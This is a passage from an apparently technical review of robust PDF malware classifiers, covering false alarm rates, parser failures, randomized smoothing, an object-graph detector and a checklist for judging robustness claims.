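Liu and colleagues give two explanations for the false alarms. The first is that robust classifiers put too much weight on catching disguised malware and too little on recognising benign files. The second is that benign PDFs have changed faster than malicious ones, which would make any classifier trained on old files less accurate.

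Their own results suggest that age accounts for a large part of the increase. All 18 classifiers in their tables had a higher FPR on the later files (at least 3.58%) than on Contagio. One classifier had no robust training and used a general-purpose language model to encode the raw text of each object. Its FPR rose from 2.26% to 24.42%, almost as high as that of Robust A+B+E.

The best comparison would be the ordinary network from 2020, which has the same features and architecture and was trained on the same files. Liu and colleagues did not test it, so we cannot separate the effect of robust training from that of old training data in their results. They did not test Robust A+B either, so we don't know whether its FPR of 0.56% would rise less on newer files.

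Property E is another possible cause, because it forces false alarms on benign documents that contain every path of a proven malicious file. The later set may contain more of these documents than Contagio does, because it includes long documents with many paths and interactive forms, which often have scripts.

The benign files may also be harder to classify than those an ordinary office receives. They include test files, and some come from a collection that the PDF Association calls its "stressful" corpus. An organisation considering the classifier could measure the FPR on its own documents, which requires no malware.

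Two of the figures that Liu and colleagues give for the 2020 work do not match its tables. They report that robust training increased the FPR by 1.78%, but in Chen and colleagues' results it rose by 1.82 percentage points, from 0.07% for the ordinary network to 1.89% for Robust A+B+E. In those results, 1.78% appears only as the FPR of three monotonic classifiers. Liu and colleagues also write that the model "only achieved a 50.8% adversarial success rate" against reverse mimicry, but the model detected 50.8% of the disguised files, so the attack succeeded with the other 49.2%.

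### Files that yield no features

A classifier can use only what its parser can read. Malware that exploits a flaw in a PDF reader often breaks the format's rules, and the reader may still open the file when a stricter parser fails.

Liu and colleagues ran seven parsers on both of their datasets, about 65,000 files, and counted the files each parser failed to finish. Poppler, which Hidost uses, failed on 632 files, or about 1%, and the standard version of pdfrw failed on 4,640, or about 7%. Of the existing parsers, MuPDF failed on the fewest files (238) and borb on the most (5,971). Liu and colleagues do not say how many of these files were malicious. If all of them were, Poppler would have failed on about 2% of the malware and pdfrw on 14.5%.

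The pdfrw figure does not apply directly to the 2020 work, because Chen and colleagues used a version modified to handle malformed malware. That version failed on only 61 of their 10,344 malicious files. But the counts show that two parsers can differ widely on the same collection, since pdfrw must have failed on at least 4,008 files that Poppler parsed.

A file that yields no features cannot be proven robust, because there is no row from which to build the ranges. Chen and colleagues left out 32 test files. Counting them as unproven would lower Robust A+B's VRA on property B from 91.86% to 91.01%. If a parser failed on 7% of malware, the VRA over all malware could not exceed 93%.

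How the scanner handles unreadable files matters more than this adjustment. If it lets them through, an attacker can bypass every proven guarantee by damaging a file so that the parser fails but the victim's PDF reader still opens it. None of the five properties covers this, because they describe changes to a tree and the parser never produces one. If the scanner blocks unreadable files, the benign ones are false alarms and should count towards the FPR. The scanner could also open unreadable files in a sandbox, but this takes longer.

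A parser may also stop partway through a file and return the paths it has found so far. The classifier then receives a row with zeros in many places that should hold ones. If the missing paths belong to more than two subtrees, neither deletion property covers the change.

Liu and colleagues wrote their own parser, Poir, which repairs malformed files. It looks for objects by scanning the whole body instead of relying on the cross-reference table, closes unterminated strings and dictionaries, and inserts an empty object when a referenced object is missing. Poir finished on every file, but its repaired version may not match what the victim's PDF reader would see. A wrong repair could be worse than a failure, because the classifier would receive incorrect features without any warning.

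Path extraction can fail even on a well-formed file. PDF allows the characters in a key to be written as numeric codes, and according to Liu and colleagues, this can prevent Hidost from extracting the correct path. If the coded spelling is not on the feature list, the change has the same effect on the network's input as a deletion. Property A therefore covers this change within one subtree and property C within two, but neither covers it in more than two. Decoding every key before extraction would solve the problem.

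### Conserved features

In 2019, Tong and colleagues proposed retraining on disguised malware while holding the conserved features fixed. This defence does not prove that the classifier is robust. Liu and colleagues tested the released version, an SVM with seven conserved path features.

Its FPR on Contagio was 4.96%, more than twice that of Robust A+B+E, but on the later files its FPR was half that of Robust A+B+E. The two classifiers detected about the same share of the later malware. Someone choosing between them on the Contagio results alone would therefore have picked Robust A+B+E, which raised more false alarms on the later files.

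Liu and colleagues also attacked both classifiers, along with their own detector. The table shows the ERA against each attack:

| Classifier | Gradient attack | Genetic attack using scores | Reverse mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust A+B+E | 0% | 81% | Over 50% |
| Conserved features | 94% | 71% | Over 50% |
| Object graph, 65,000-file corpus | 98% | 99% | 100% |

The genetic attack worked better than the gradient attack against the conserved-features classifier, although it used less information. An attacker with full knowledge could run either, so the classifier's robustness to such an attacker is at most 71%. The 94% robustness measured with the gradient attack mainly shows that this attack was poor at finding evasive rows.

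The approach also depends on choosing the right features to conserve. A new exploit may need different paths, and someone would have to identify them before retraining.

### CertRob and randomized smoothing

*CertRob* (Gao and Yan, 2024) uses randomized smoothing to give PDF malware classifiers another kind of guarantee. A smoothed classifier makes many randomly altered copies of an input, labels each copy and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large, a small change to the input cannot reverse it, because the altered copies would have nearly the same distribution as before. The proof uses only the votes, so it works with any underlying classifier, including decision trees and networks too large for a verifier.

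*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) describes CertRob as combining smoothing with constraints on the features. CertRob also uses Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction, to set priorities. The paper lists it as certified against attacks that change real files, but does not report its accuracy, false positive rate or the size of its guarantee.

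They built a smoothed detector of their own for Windows programs, and a worked example from their paper shows what such a certificate contains. Suppose the classifier labels 90 of 100 altered copies malicious. Allowing for chance, they calculate with 99.9% confidence that at least 78% of all possible copies would get that label. With a noise level σ of 0.3, the certified radius is

```
radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(0.78) = 0.3 · 0.77 ≈ 0.23
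```

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The classifier should keep its label for any input within a straight-line distance of 0.23 from the original.

A radius of 0.23 would guarantee nothing for Hidost features, because adding or removing a single path is already a distance of 1. Changing k paths is a distance of √k, and insertion under /Root/Pages in the example file can change 1,190 features, a distance of about 34.5. Smoothing can be adapted to binary features by flipping them at random and certifying robustness to a set number of flips, but this brings back the limit on changed features that Chen and colleagues had rejected.

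Smoothing also takes more computation, since Giri and colleagues run the classifier 50 times for each file. Unlike a sound interval proof, their certificates can be wrong by chance. Each holds with 99.9% confidence, so about three could be wrong in a test of 3,416 files.

The radius formula comes from a proof that assumes normally distributed noise is added to every feature. Giri and colleagues instead switch off whole groups of features and add noise to a tenth of those that remain, so the formula may not hold for their classifier. Their attack test is also weak evidence for smoothing. After a program rewrote malware without changing its behaviour, their unprotected classifier still detected 99.80% of the files, and the smoothed one detected 99.86%.

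### The object-graph detector

Liu and colleagues argue that robust training cannot make up for fragile features, so they replace the path list with a graph of the PDF's objects. Their program converts each object into short lines, each with a key, the type of its value and the value. In the example file, one line shows that /OpenAction/JS holds a reference to the object with the exploit.

A language model then learns from unlabelled PDFs by predicting hidden entries and whether one object refers to another. It turns each object into a list of 512 numbers. A graph neural network combines each object's numbers with those of linked objects and labels the file. The language model receives keys and types but not values, so this detector, like Hidost, does not analyse what a script does.

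The 0.07% FPR in the paper's abstract is for Contagio, where the ordinary network had also reached 0.07% in 2020. Liu and colleagues also write that comparable robust classifiers have an FPR 71 times higher. This is true of the conserved-features classifier, but the FPR of Robust A+B+E is 27 times higher. On the later files, these ratios fall to 2.6 and 5.3 respectively.

Even the FPR of 4.77% on the later files may be too favourable, because the language model was trained on 65,000 unlabelled files that included the later test set. With a language model trained only on the 20,000 Contagio files, the classifier had an FPR of 8.60% and detected 42% of the reverse mimicry files instead of 100%. The larger corpus might have helped even without the test files, but the experiment doesn't show this. The results with the smaller corpus are therefore a safer guide to how a scanner would perform on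 unseen files.

The detector was 100% robust to reverse mimicry and to random noise added to the objects' numbers. Its scores of 98% and 99% against the other two attacks are hard to compare with those of the path-based classifiers. The gradient attack could change a much smaller share of the graph than of the path features. In a PDF with 1,000 objects, it could add or remove up to 1,000 of the million possible links between objects, whereas it could flip up to 1,000 of about 3,500 path features for Robust A+B+E.

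Reverse mimicry was the only attack on the detector that produced real PDFs, and it used no feedback from the classifier. A search guided by the classifier's score, such as EvadeML, would be a much harder test. The reverse mimicry files may also have been very similar to one another. When Liu and colleagues replaced the graph network with one that averaged the objects' numbers, detection fell from 100% to 0%, while accuracy on the later files fell by only half a percentage point.

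The object-graph detector has the best measured results of the defences compared here, but its robustness isn't proven for any file. Proving it would be harder than for Hidost features, because inserting pages adds objects to the graph instead of changing inputs in a fixed list from 0 to 1.

### A checklist for new claims

Anyone judging a new claim of verified robustness can start with these questions:

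1. **Property:** Which edits does the proof allow, and does it cover insertion and deletion together? Can a permitted edit to a real file produce features outside the proven ranges?
2. **Parser:** How many files could the parser not read, and do they count as unproven? What does the scanner do with them?
3. **Data:** Are the test files newer than everything used to build the classifier, including the feature list and any unlabelled training files?
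4. **Seed:** How much do the VRA and FPR vary when someone repeats the training with different random seeds?
5. **FPR:** How many false alarms does the classifier raise on recent documents from the place where it will be used, and what share of all alarms would be real there?
6. **Attacks:** Has anyone attacked the classifier with working files, outside the limits of the property and with knowledge of the defence? If an attack with more information did worse than one with less, its score says little about robustness.
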